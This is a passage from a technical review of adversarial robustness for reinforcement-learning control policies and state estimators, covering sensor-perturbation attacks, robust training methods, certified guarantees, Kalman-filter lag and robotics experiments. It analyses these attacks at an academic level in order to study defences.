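Zhang and colleagues also prove that the reward lost to the strongest attack is at most

α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the true and the false reading. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single reward.

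This bound is very loose for typical values of γ. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, but the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if D stays below about 0.01. Its main use is to suggest a training method that penalises the policy for changing its action when the readings change within the attacker's budget.

For a policy trained with PPO, the penalty at each state is the largest squared change in the average action that any permitted reading can cause, scaled by the variance of the actions. To estimate this maximum, Zhang and colleagues either search for the worst reading with noisy gradient steps or calculate an upper bound on the change.

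The penalty worked very well for a simulated humanoid. The strongest of five attacks cut the ordinary policy's reward from 5,271 to 884. With the penalty and the gradient search, the policy earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. For the one-legged hopper, the same method raised the reward under attack only from 734 to 1,403. Simply training on attacked readings worked much worse, leaving the hopper with a reward of 174 or less even without an attack.

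These experiments also show that a weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. A hopper trained with the upper-bound version of the penalty earned 3,698 under an older attack, about the same as with no attack, but only 1,224 under the strongest attack.

In the tank example, the penalty favours a policy that reacts less strongly to the readings. If the simple policy adds only a tenth of the gap instead of half, the swing caused by an offset that alternates between +2 and −2 cm falls from 0.67 to 0.11 cm, close to the 0.07 cm with the filter. But a leak of 0.2 cm per step then lowers the level by 2 cm instead of 0.4 cm. A constant offset of +2 cm still lowers the level to 48 cm, however gently the policy reacts.

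### Training against a learned attacker

Penalising action changes treats all states alike, although an error may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bridges over a deep valley. The short, narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the longer, wider one makes sense in fog.

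A policy can learn this kind of caution if it trains against an attacker who plans ahead. Suppose the tank's pump is damaged below 49 cm and the tank overflows at 60 cm. A policy that aims for a reading of 52 cm keeps the true level between 50 and 54 cm under any constant offset of up to 2 cm. The policy can't detect the offset, but the offset does no harm at that level. Putting an estimator in front of a fixed policy doesn't change the policy's target level.

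In ATLA, the attacker is a second network trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the true state, chooses a perturbation within the budget, and is rewarded with the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between the two networks, holding one fixed while the other learns, and needs about twice as many simulator steps.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker. They build on SAC, an algorithm that already trains a network to estimate the total future reward after each action. Since the attacker gains whatever the policy loses, the same network can identify harmful perturbations. One version of their method, VALT-EPS, mixes random perturbations with the worst one that a gradient search finds. The other, VALT-SOFT, gives more harmful perturbations a higher probability.

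The table gives the average reward without an attack, then the lowest average under any of eight kinds of perturbation. The learned-attacker column shows results for a SAC version of alternating training. Most policies in the last three columns were also trained with the action-change penalty.

| Robot | Plain SAC | Action-change penalty | Learned attacker | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
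| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

Without an attack, VALT-EPS reduced the HalfCheetah's normal reward by 45% but the other robots' by at most 4%. No method was the most robust in every case, and the simple penalty did best on Walker2d. Even with VALT-SOFT, the Ant lost 59% of its reward under the worst attack.

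The 45% loss of reward on HalfCheetah may also overstate the loss on real hardware, where readings are never perfect, because most of the plain policy's advantage depended on exact readings. Under random perturbations within the same budget, the plain policy's reward fell from 10,985 to 6,411, while the VALT-EPS policy still earned 5,900.

These figures aren't comparable with the rewards Xiong and colleagues reported for their denoiser, because the attackers in their main tests did not know about it.

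### Guarantees from added noise

A policy that survives eight attacks may still fail against a ninth. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee that covers every attack within a budget, including those of an attacker who sees all past states and actions and adapts to them. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each reading before the policy receives it. If the policy then succeeds with probability p when there is no attack, its probability of success under attack is at least

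Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and B is the attacker's budget. For a policy that succeeds in 95% of noisy runs, the guaranteed success rate is 74% when B equals σ and 36% when B is twice σ. Intuitively, the added noise hides perturbations that are small compared with it.

The budget B limits the square root of the sum of all squared perturbations over the whole run, whereas ε limits each step separately. If the tank's defender adds noise of 1 cm, a budget of 1 cm allows one reading to be off by 1 cm, or each of 60 readings to be off by only 0.13 cm. A constant offset of 2 cm over 60 steps has a total size of 15.5 cm. To keep the 74% guarantee against this offset, the defender would have to add noise of 15.5 cm to every reading, which would make the level sensor almost useless.

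Kumar and colleagues found the same limitation in Pong. Their guarantees were useful for a version that ended after one goal, typically around 100 steps, but did not scale to the full game. In the short version and in a cart-pole task, the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under an actual attack.

In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) tried to raise such guarantees by training the policy to maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], where X is the total reward and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so the policy gives up some average reward to avoid very bad runs. With β = −0.1, an average of 95 with a variance of 100 scores 90, while an average of 100 with a variance of 400 scores 80.

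In experiments by Li and colleagues, including a simulated lunar lander and a cart-pole, moderate risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed reward, especially for larger budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly conservative and lowered the guarantee. The calculation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, which Li and colleagues justify by saying that this observation affects everything that follows. In the tank, the effect of a single false reading soon fades, so this assumption leaves out the sustained offset that does the most damage.

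Certificates of this kind are not a reason to prefer raw readings to an estimator. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues allows the policy to depend on the past, so a filter and a policy can count together as one policy, as long as the defender adds the noise before the filter. The filter would then also remove some of the noise, so the guarantee might reduce performance less in normal operation.

### A Kalman filter inside the policy

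An engineer can also keep the structure of a filter without writing down a plant model. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built the Kalman filter's prediction and update steps into a layer of the policy network. The layer's internal state consists of learned quantities, which need not correspond to anything physical. The network uses the readings and actions to compute an input that moves the prediction, an observation to compare with the prediction, and a noise variance for that observation.

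The layer then predicts and corrects in the usual way, with a separate gain for each quantity. Training adjusts all of its parameters to increase the reward, and its internal state does not have to match the plant's.

Luis and colleagues compared this layer with other kinds of memory on nine simulated control tasks with random Gaussian noise in the readings. The alternatives were a GRU (a standard recurrent network), Mamba (a newer sequence model), a transformer, and the same layer without the correction step. All used the same training algorithm and had similar numbers of parameters, except that the GRU had about 40% more. The Kalman layer was best or comparable to the best in five of the nine tasks. The GRU, Mamba and the transformer each failed completely in some tasks, barely matching a policy with no memory.

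The most informative comparison is with the uncorrected layer, which also remembered past readings but didn't weigh new observations against a prediction according to their uncertainty. Adding this step improved the overall result significantly, which suggests that the structure of a filter helps even when its parameters are learned. But in a further test with increasing noise on six tasks, the Kalman layer was the most robust in only three, the transformer in two and the uncorrected layer in one.

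None of these tests involved an attacker. The misleading observations in the paper's illustration of an "adversarial" episode are an unlucky random draw. The design also gives an attacker two openings that the tank's filter does not. The ordinary filter's gain doesn't depend on the readings, but here the network computes the noise variance from them, so a false reading might lower that variance and be given more weight. The network also passes the current reading directly to its final layers, alongside the filtered state, so a perturbation can reach the action without being filtered.

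### What an operator can still monitor

Supporters of a separate estimator can reply that a learned memory is hard to inspect. The tank's filter reports a level in centimetres, which an operator can check against a gauge, and an innovation that should have a variance of 1.25. The internal state of a recurrent policy has no physical units. In one experiment, the Kalman layer of Luis and colleagues kept 128 learned quantities, and an operator could not interpret a fault in one of them.

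A GRU doesn't predict the next reading, so it has no innovation (the difference between observation and prediction) to monitor. The Kalman layer computes one from its learned observation and its prediction. An engineer could record the innovation's normal range and set an alarm on it. But training rewarded good control, not accurate prediction, so the innovation might stay small when the readings contradict the physics, or grow large when nothing is wrong.

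A policy that works on raw readings can still have a conventional alarm if a Kalman filter runs alongside it, as in the earlier tank example. Errors in the filter's estimate then don't affect the policy's actions. If the alarm goes off, the filter's predicted readings could briefly replace the sensor's, although the policy would need to have trained with such replacements to use them reliably.

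## What lag and estimation error cost, and whether training on estimates recovers it

When a pipe bursts, a policy that uses raw readings receives the full effect in its next input, while a policy behind a filter receives it gradually over several inputs, because the filter adds only a share of each innovation to its estimate. How much this delay harms control depends mainly on whether the filter's model predicted the change.

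### Where the lag comes from

Changes that the model predicts reach the estimate without delay. If the policy adds 1 cm of water to the tank, the filter raises its prediction by 1 cm in the same step. An unmodelled change reaches the estimate only through the gain. If someone empties a bucket into the tank, the estimate closes a fifth of the remaining difference at each reading, so it reflects about half the change after 3 readings and about 90% after 10.

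A steady unmodelled change leaves a permanent lag. Suppose an unmetered leak drains 1 cm per sample, and the estimate is already e too high. The level then falls 1 cm further than the filter predicts, so the prediction is e + 1 too high, and the correction leaves a share 1 − K of that. The error settles where

e = (1 − K)(e + 1), or e = (1 − K)/K

With K = 0.2, the estimate stays 4 cm above the true level, a lag of 4 samples. The table compares this lag with the fraction of an alternating perturbation that passes through the estimator, which is K/(2 − K) for the tank.

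| Gain K | Lag behind a steady leak (samples) | Samples to absorb 90% of a sudden change | Share of an alternating perturbation that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Lowering the gain from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the effect of the alternating perturbation but more than doubles the lag. A constant offset, the most damaging attack, still passes through in full at every gain in the table, so the extra lag gives no lasting protection against it.

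The lag also lowers the water level itself. Under the same leak, a policy that adds half the gap between 50 cm and the level it receives holds the tank at 48 cm when it receives raw readings, but at only 44 cm when it receives the filter's estimates.

An engineer can remove the steady lag by making the leak a second state variable, which the filter estimates along with the level. The leak estimate keeps changing until the innovation averages zero, and by then the lag is gone. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) used a disturbance estimator for a similar purpose in a hardware test under crosswind, and the steady position error fell to zero. The drawback is that a slowly drifting false reading looks just like a leak. If an attacker adds an error to the tank's reading that grows by 0.1 cm at each step, the ordinary filter shows a steady innovation of 0.5 cm, which a test over many steps might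 catch. A filter that also estimates the leak treats the drift as part of the leak, so the innovation returns to zero.

### From lag to instability

A correction that arrives late enough pushes the plant the wrong way. Engineers express such delays as phase, where 360° is one full cycle of an oscillation. If the delays around the loop add up to 180°, not counting the sign reversal that makes the feedback corrective, the policy adds water when it should drain it. The oscillation grows if the loop also amplifies it.

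A plain low-pass filter, x̂(t) = (1 − K)x̂(t−1) + K y(t), has no plant model, so it delays the effects of the policy's own actions as well. If the oscillation advances by an angle ω at each step, the filter delays it by

φ = arctan[(1 − K) sin ω / (1 − (1 − K) cos ω)]

With K = 0.2 and a 20-step cycle, ω is 18° and the delay is 46°, or about two and a half steps.

The tank on its own remains stable despite this, although the level is more likely to overshoot. If a long inlet pipe delays the effect of each command by four more steps, a policy that adds 30% of the gap is still stable on raw readings, because oscillations grow only above 35%. The low-pass filter lowers that limit to 28%, so the same policy makes the level oscillate more and more widely, in cycles of about 31 steps. At that cycle length, the tank contributes 96° of delay, the pipe 47° and the filter 37°, for a total of 180°.

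A Kalman filter that tracks the water in the pipe restores the limit to 35%, because the policy's own actions no longer cause any lag. This requires the filter's model to be correct, and how much model error a loop can tolerate is a separate question.

For a linear plant with a known state, the linear-quadratic regulator issues commands proportional to the state, chosen to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. In continuous time, it stays stable even if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger. In 1978, John Doyle showed by counterexample that no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

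Doyle's plant has two coupled variables that both grow if left alone. A sensor measures only the first, and the actuator pushes only the second. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by more than the fraction 1/(df), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the penalty on deviations and σ is the strength of the assumed process noise. If both are close to zero, df is 16 and the loop tolerates an actuator 6.25% too strong, the largest margin possible. If both are 60, df is 100 and the tolerance is 1%. Larger values shrink the tolerance toward zero, so adding the filter removes the guarantee.

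Some filtered loops are robust even without a guarantee. In the tank without the pipe, the half-the-gap policy tolerates a pump up to 4 times as strong as expected when it acts on raw readings, and up to 28 times as strong when it acts on the filter's estimates. *Allowable parameter variations and robustness recovery in LQG regulators* finds that such regulators often tolerate only small model errors when combined with a Kalman filter, but under some conditions can tolerate errors as large as they could without it.

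A common way to recover the margins is to design the filter for much more process noise than the plant really has, with the extra noise entering where the actuator acts. This raises the filter's gain, which makes the loop more stable but also makes the estimator follow false readings more closely, so it defends less well against manipulation.

### A wrong model and misplaced confidence

The lag formula also gives the error caused by a wrong model. The estimate is off by (1 − K)/K times the model's error at each step, so the pump that delivers 10% too little while filling the tank causes an error of 0.4 cm with K = 0.2 and 0.9 cm with K = 0.1. The error is larger with the smaller K because a slower filter relies more on its model.

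Some controlled systems change so much that their models no longer apply. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) considers a four-legged robot whose motors fail in two legs. The robot may then drag its body along the ground, while a conventional estimator still assumes normal foot contact patterns. The paper replaces that estimator with a network trained on the true velocity in simulation.

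Misjudging the noise can do as much harm. Suppose the engineer sets the tank's process noise to Q = 0.0005, a hundredth of its true value. The gain falls to 0.022, and the filter computes its typical error as 0.15 cm. The actual error is 1.05 cm, seven times as large and slightly larger than the error from reading the sensor directly. Under the steady leak, the filter's estimate would lag the true level by 44 samples.

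The mistake would be visible in the innovation, whose variance is about twice what the filter predicts. But an alarm set at three standard deviations of the predicted innovation would go off once in 26 steps instead of once in 370. An operator tired of false alarms might raise the threshold, which would let an attacker alter the readings more without triggering the alarm.

This kind of overconfidence occurs in practice. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (2026) studied an estimator that infers an agent's state from its actions. If errors are Gaussian and the stated uncertainty is correct, about 68% of them should fall within one standard deviation. In an example run, only about a third of the position errors and just over a quarter of the velocity errors did.

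That run came from a policy trained partly to keep the estimator's error small. With policies trained only for their task, the estimator diverged in 30% of cases. So the same estimator code can perform better or worse depending on the policy.

One response is to stop assuming Gaussian errors. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (2026) represents the error of a learned velocity sensor with a set that should contain the true value with a stated probability. On a 53-metre walk, the resulting filter's position error was 0.28 m, compared with 0.35 m and 1.34 m for two baseline filters. This method improves the filter's uncertainty estimates for the kinds of error in its data, which would not include an attacker's.

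### When the filter and the policy can be designed separately

For a linear plant with an exactly known model, Gaussian noise of known size and a quadratic cost, the best controller for the true state is also the best controller for the Kalman filter's estimate. This result, called the separation principle, lets an engineer design the controller as if the state were known, design the filter independently, and connect the two.

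The tank shows why this works. Call the true level minus 50 cm the gap, and leave out noise. With the half-the-gap policy,

gap(t+1) = 0.5·gap(t) − 0.5·error(t)

error(t+1) = 0.8·error(t)

The estimation error affects the gap, but not vice versa. Each shrinks at its own rate, so if the estimator and controller designs are both stable, the combined system is too. In Doyle's example, however, the model was wrong, so the controller's actions fed back into the estimation error.

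If the principle held for learned policies, training on estimates would recover nothing. The next table shows this for the tank. Training sets what share of the gap to add by minimising the average squared deviation from 50 cm, with no penalty for pumping and no leaks during training. The last column adds the steady leak of 1 cm per step.

| Policy trained on | Policy runs on | Share of the gap it adds | Typical deviation (cm) | Drop under the leak (cm) |
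|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | True level | All | 0.22 | 1 |
| True level | Raw readings | All | 1.02 | 1 |
| True level | Estimates | All | 0.50 | 5 |
| Estimates | Estimates | All | 0.50 | 5 |
| Raw readings | Raw readings | One fifth | 0.50 | 5 |
| Raw readings | Estimates | One fifth | 0.58 | 9 |

The third and fourth rows are identical, as the principle implies, but the fifth row surprisingly matches them too. A policy that adds the whole estimated gap makes the filter predict exactly 50 cm every time. The estimated gap is then always a fifth of the gap in the raw reading, so the policy issues the same commands as one that adds a fifth of the raw gap. Much of the performance loss associated with the filter therefore comes from having to avoid overreacting to a noisy sensor, and a policy trained on raw readings has the same loss.

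In the last row, the policy and the filter are mismatched. The policy has learned to be cautious because its readings were noisy, and the filter then adds more caution.

A neural policy on a nonlinear plant doesn't meet the conditions, partly because the best action can depend on how uncertain the estimate is. In the earlier tank example, the pump is damaged below 49 cm. If water is expensive, a policy trained on true levels might learn to hold 49.2 cm. If that policy then ran on estimates with a typical error of 0.45 cm, the true level would be below 49 cm about a third of the time. A policy trained on those estimates could learn to aim for 50 cm, which would cut that to about 1%.

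The policy's actions can also change how much the sensors reveal. A drone that turns its camera away from a landmark loses information about its position, whereas in a linear plant with fixed noise, the filter's accuracy doesn't depend on the actions. Finally, training only approximates the best policy, and only for inputs like those in the training data. Estimation errors persist from one step to the next, so a policy trained on exact states may never have encountered a run of inputs that are all slightly wrong in the same direction.

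### The cart-pole comparison

McAllister and Rasmussen tested the mismatch in the table's last row on their simulated cart-pole. A cheap camera measured the cart's position and the pole's angle 30 times a second, with typical errors of 3 cm and 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees). Velocities came from differences between frames, so their errors were 30 times as large per second. Each run lasted two seconds. All four methods shared the same 22 seconds of recorded data and learned model of the plant.

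McAllister and Rasmussen built on PILCO, which improves a policy by predicting how whole runs will go. The baseline version used raw readings both in those predictions and when the policy ran. A second method kept the baseline's policy and added a filter only when it ran. McAllister and Rasmussen's version also included the filter in the predictions. This takes extra work because the future readings are unknown, so the filter's future estimates are random and the method has to predict their distribution. A fourth method also trained through the filter but used only the most likely plant model, ignoring uncertainty about the model.

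Training through the filter roughly doubled how hard the policy pushed the cart for a given lean near the upright position. It pushed with 81.7 newtons per radian, compared with 39.1 for the policies trained on raw readings. On raw readings, a typical angle error would make this policy give an unwanted push of 2.5 newtons, a quarter of the maximum force. The filter made the errors smaller, so the policy could react faster without such large unwanted pushes and was more likely to catch a falling pole.

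Over 100 runs of each method, adding the filter only at run time helped, and training the policy through it helped considerably more. The fourth method was predicted to give nearly perfect control but did far worse in the actual runs. The benefit of training with the estimator in the loop therefore depends on simulating the loop realistically, including uncertainty about the plant.

In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Action Gaussian-POMDPs*, a later version of the work, McAllister and Rasmussen note that the method handles only random noise added to quantities the sensors measure. Reviewers for the NIPS 2017 conference found the results convincing but noted that they covered a single simulated system, and one asked whether the 100 runs came from one trained controller or 100. In the 2016 account, the runs appear to be repeated runs of one controller per method,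 so they give little indication of how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

The comparison also tests only one kind of mismatch. Its mismatched policy was trained on noisy readings, which made it too conservative when used with the filter. A policy trained on true states could instead be too aggressive.

### Trained on true states, run on estimates

*Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (Ji, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tests this with three policies on the Mini Cheetah, a real four-legged robot that has no sensor for its forward velocity. The first policy trained in simulation on the true velocity, then used a Kalman filter's estimate on the robot. The second trained together with a network that estimated velocity, foot height and foot contact. The third had no estimator and worked directly from current and recent readings of the joint and motion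 sensors. The table gives the highest average speeds, in metres per second.

| Policy | Normal ground | Slippery plate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true velocity, run on a Kalman filter | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| No estimator | 3.20 | 3.14 |
| Trained together with its estimator | 3.33 | 3.25 |

The first policy was 35% slower than the third on normal ground, but the difference can't all be attributed to training with true states. The Kalman filter needed to know which feet were on the ground. The robot's built-in contact estimator assumed a regular gait, which the learned policy did not have, so Ji and colleagues inferred contact from a threshold on the knee joints. A better filter might have closed part of the gap. It is also hard to credit the learned estimator, because the policy in the middle row did not have one and came within 4% of the best speed.

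Their simulation gives a cleaner comparison. In the sequential version, a policy was first trained on true states, and a network then learned to estimate those states from the trained policy's runs. This version's typical error in following a forward speed command was 0.136 m/s, compared with 0.111 m/s when the policy and estimator trained together and 0.173 m/s with no estimator. For turning, the policy with no estimator did best by a small margin.

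The estimator was much more accurate after joint training, with a forward velocity error of 0.024 m/s instead of 0.060. Ji and colleagues suggest that a policy trained with an estimator learns to avoid states where the estimator is unreliable. This is plausible and fits the finding that other policies made an estimator diverge, but Ji and colleagues did not test it separately.

Other methods train the policy and the estimator separately. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a drone policy on the true wind forces and other disturbances, then switched it to a learned estimate of them. The paper argues that this avoids the instability and heavy data requirements of learning everything at once. Those advantages could hold even if joint training gives a somewhat better final policy. The paper also found that a simple, roughly linear correction accounted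 for most of the difference between simulated and real disturbance estimates. *KiVi* (2025), in its review of walking robots, describes one-stage and two-stage methods as performing comparably.

The policies in *Learning on the Fly* (2025) and *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) flew real drones using positions from a motion-capture system, whose external cameras track the drone 100 or 200 times a second. Their results therefore don't show how much performance drops when a policy relies on an onboard estimate.

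### Simulating the estimator's errors

A policy can also train on true states corrupted by errors like those the estimator makes. The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone that used only its onboard sensors and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A camera and motion sensors tracked the drone's movement, a network located the racing gates, and a Kalman filter used the gates to correct drift in the tracking. The policy received the resulting estimate.

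Swift's designers first trained its policy in an idealised simulation. They then flew it on motion-capture data while recording what the onboard estimator would have reported. From the differences between the two over about 50 seconds of flight, they modelled the estimator's errors as smooth, persistent drifts. They then trained the policy further in a simulation that included those drifts and a correction to the drone's dynamics.

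In simulated tests with realistic estimation errors, neither a policy trained on perfect states nor a planner following a precomputed fastest path could finish a single lap. Both improved with access to the error model, but only Swift's approach finished reliably. This is strong evidence that the mismatch can be severe on a fast, unstable plant, and that training can recover much of the loss. Training also rewarded the drone for keeping the next gate in view, so part of the recovery came from flying in a way that made estimation easier.

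*Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) uses the same idea on walking robots. It trained a small network on motion-capture data to predict the errors of the model inside a Kalman filter. The network corrects the filter on the real robot and supplies realistic errors while the policy trains in simulation.

An estimator that takes its own earlier outputs as input also needs to be trained on them, as the diffusion denoiser DMBP was. The estimator in *TRACE* (2026) receives a 30-step history that includes its earlier estimates of tilt and speed. It trains first with slightly noisy true values in place of those estimates, then with its own previous outputs.

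Training on simulated errors requires knowing which errors to simulate. Swift's error model came from one track, one camera and one style of flying. If further training changes how the policy flies, the errors may change too.

### The estimator in the training loop

Joint training removes that problem because the policy always trains on the current estimator's errors. In the method of Ji and colleagues, each round of simulated walking updates both networks. The estimator learns to match the true velocity, foot height and contact, and the policy learns to earn reward using the estimator's current output. If the feet slip and the velocity estimate gets worse, the policy learns to move more conservatively.

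*Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) still uses this framework to estimate velocity and foot contact, and the robot with failed legs described above uses it to estimate velocity. *P3* (2026) uses a variation in which a variational autoencoder turns past readings into a randomly sampled code for the policy, and one combined loss trains both the encoder and the policy.

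In Ji and colleagues' tests, the estimator was less accurate on the real robot than in simulation. Its forward velocity error on normal ground was 0.107 m/s, more than four times the simulated figure. The contact estimate arrived 0.04 seconds late, in which time a robot running at 3.33 m/s covers 13 cm. They attribute the delay to the give in the robot's chain drives and rubber feet, and to the 0.02-second spacing of the joint readings in the estimator's input.

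On normal ground, Ji and colleagues' learned estimator was less accurate on forward velocity than a Kalman filter running in parallel, whose error was 0.078 m/s. The policy using the learned estimate still followed forward commands better than any other they tested. They suppose that the policy's other inputs made up for the error, since it receives the raw readings alongside the estimate.

Joint training can also adjust a conventional estimator. In the crosswind experiment, *End-to-end QP-based policies* tuned the controller's costs and the disturbance estimator together over simulated runs, and the tuned system corrected the position faster than two hand-tuned controllers. The comparison favours automatic tuning over hand tuning, but it doesn't show whether tuning the two parts together was better than automatically tuning each one separately.

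Training the estimator and policy together also makes them dependent on each other. *GAIT* (2026) notes that learned estimators usually train on data from one particular policy, so their accuracy elsewhere is uncertain. The paper reduces this problem by building knowledge of the robot's structure into its network. After training only on trotting, the network beat an earlier learned estimator on bounding, a gait it had not seen. An engineer who retrains the policy should still expect to recheck the estimator.

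### Does the policy resist attack or learn to trust the estimator?

Ordinary training does not teach a policy to discount an estimate that is usually right. Suppose the tank has a second, cruder level gauge with a typical error of 2 cm, and the policy receives its reading alongside the filter's estimate. The best combination of the two current values gives the estimate 95% of the weight. If an attacker shifts the main sensor's reading by a constant 2 cm, the combined level is soon wrong by 1.9 cm, even though the second gauge has not been tampered with.

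If training includes random constant offsets in the main sensor, with a typical size of 2 cm, the estimate's weight falls to 49% and the same attack causes an error of just under 1 cm. The policy becomes more resistant to the kinds of error it trained on, but its typical error in normal operation rises from 0.44 to 1.05 cm.

By this reasoning, none of the three ways of training makes a policy resistant to manipulated readings by default. The steeper cart-pole policy, for example, pushes twice as hard for each radian of error in the estimate, so any false angle that gets through the filter has about twice the immediate effect. Training produced this stronger response because the filter removes random noise, but it also makes the policy more exposed to errors that the filter lets through.

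Swift's training may be a partial exception. It included persistent drifts, so the policy might tolerate a slow false drift of similar size and shape. But a GPS attacker wouldn't have to stay within the range recorded in 50 seconds of flight without an attack. A policy that avoids states where estimation is difficult could also give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the attacker could make estimation difficult in other states too.

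A more basic objection is that an attacker can bypass the estimator if the policy also receives raw readings, as it does in the walking robots. Raw readings probably help in ordinary operation by compensating for lag and estimation errors, so withholding them for security could bring back some of the performance loss that joint training had removed. None of these experiments on training with estimates included an attacker, so the claims that such training makes policies more resistant to manipulation and that it makes them rely too heavily on estimates are both inferences.

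### An experiment to measure the cost

A useful experiment would hold the plant, the estimator and the amount of training fixed, and change only what the policy trains on. It could start with the cart-pole, then move to a walking robot or a drone. One policy would train on true states, one on true states with simulated estimation errors, one on the output of a fixed Kalman filter, and one, equipped with memory, on raw readings. Each would need at least ten independent training runs, since a single lucky or unlucky run could reverse the ranking.

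The policy trained on true states would run twice, first on true states and then on the filter's estimates. The difference between the two runs is the performance lost to estimation without retraining. Training a policy on the filter's estimates would then show how much of that loss training recovers, and comparing this policy with the one that has its own memory would show whether the separate filter is worth having. A jointly trained estimator should be an additional case, because it changes both the estimator and the training method, which makes the result hard to interpret.

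The test runs should include pushes, leaks or gusts that the filter's model leaves out, along with actuators 10% or 20% weaker and stronger than expected. Without these, the lag would hardly show, and the filter would seem to barely reduce performance. The experimenters should repeat the runs at several filter gains, then attack every version with the same limit on changes to the sensor readings, using attacks optimised through the whole control loop. If the policy trained on estimates is faster without an attack but loses more than the others under attack, it has learned to rely on the filter.

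## How far an estimator can be hardened against attack

Lowering the gain is the simplest way to harden an estimator, because each reading then moves the estimate less. The tank's optimal gain is 0.2. The table shows, in centimetres, how lower gains affect the estimator's ordinary accuracy and its response to four kinds of bad reading.

| Gain K | Typical error, no attack | Typical error if sensor noise rises to 3 cm | Largest shift from a total budget of 3 cm | Stealthy drift per step | Final shift from a constant 2 cm offset |
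|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 2 |

The total budget limits the square root of the sum of all squared perturbations, as in Kumar and colleagues' guarantees. The stealthy attacker holds the innovation at three standard deviations.

Halving the gain to 0.1 halves the stealthy drift and raises the typical error by only 0.07 cm, but it more than doubles the lag. It has no lasting benefit against a constant offset. A low gain therefore looks more or less useful depending on the attack the analyst assumes, and the three main papers on this trade-off each assume a different one.

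### A budget for the whole window

*Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* uses the total budget. It treats the estimator as a fixed set of weights L that turns the list Y of all readings in a window into the estimate LY. The paper compares two quantities:

normal error = E‖x − LY‖²

worst-case error = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖x − L(Y + δ)‖² ]

Here E is the average over the random noise, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and δ is the attacker's change to the whole list. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker chooses δ after the noise has occurred, and so knows the estimator's current error exactly.

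If the state is a single number, the best attack is easy to find. Changing the readings in proportion to their weights moves the estimate as far as the budget allows, which is ε‖L‖, and the attacker picks the direction that adds to the existing error e. The error grows from |e| to |e| + ε‖L‖, and squaring gives

worst-case error = normal error + 2ε‖L‖·E|e| + ε²‖L‖²

For the tank's filter, ‖L‖ is 1/3. An attack budget of 3 cm raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.71 + 1.00 = 1.91. With a gain of 0.1, the error starts higher, at 0.27, but rises only to 1.31.

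With several state variables there is no such formula, but the paper proves that the gap between the two errors lies between

2ε·E‖Lᵀe‖ + ε²λ_min and 2ε·E‖Lᵀe‖ + ε²λ_max

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The window usually contains more readings than there are state variables, which makes λ_min zero. For small budgets the term in ε dominates, so the two bounds nearly agree.

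The gap is widest for plants whose readings reveal part of the state only weakly. In one of the paper's examples, the state consists of a position and a speed, and the sensor measures only the position. Each unit of speed moves the position by ρ per step. If ρ is 0.1, one extra unit of speed changes six successive readings by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5, which gives a Euclidean norm of 0.74. An attacker with a total budget of 0.5 in that norm can therefore imitate a speed change of 0.67. If ρ is about 3.2, the same attacker can imitate a change of only 0.02.

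The observability gramian collects these effects in one matrix, the sum of (Fᵗ)ᵀHᵀHFᵗ over the steps t in the window. Its small eigenvalues correspond to combinations of state variables that hardly affect the readings. An estimator needs large weights to recover those combinations, and these weights also amplify false readings. For the ordinary Kalman filter, the paper proves that the gap has a lower bound that rises as the gramian shrinks and an upper bound that falls as the gramian's smallest eigenvalue grows.

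Observability matters more than stability in these results, although stability was decisive for stealthy attacks. One reason is that the attacker has a limited total budget and so can't continue the attack indefinitely. Another is that the simplified bounds exclude plants that are unstable on their own.

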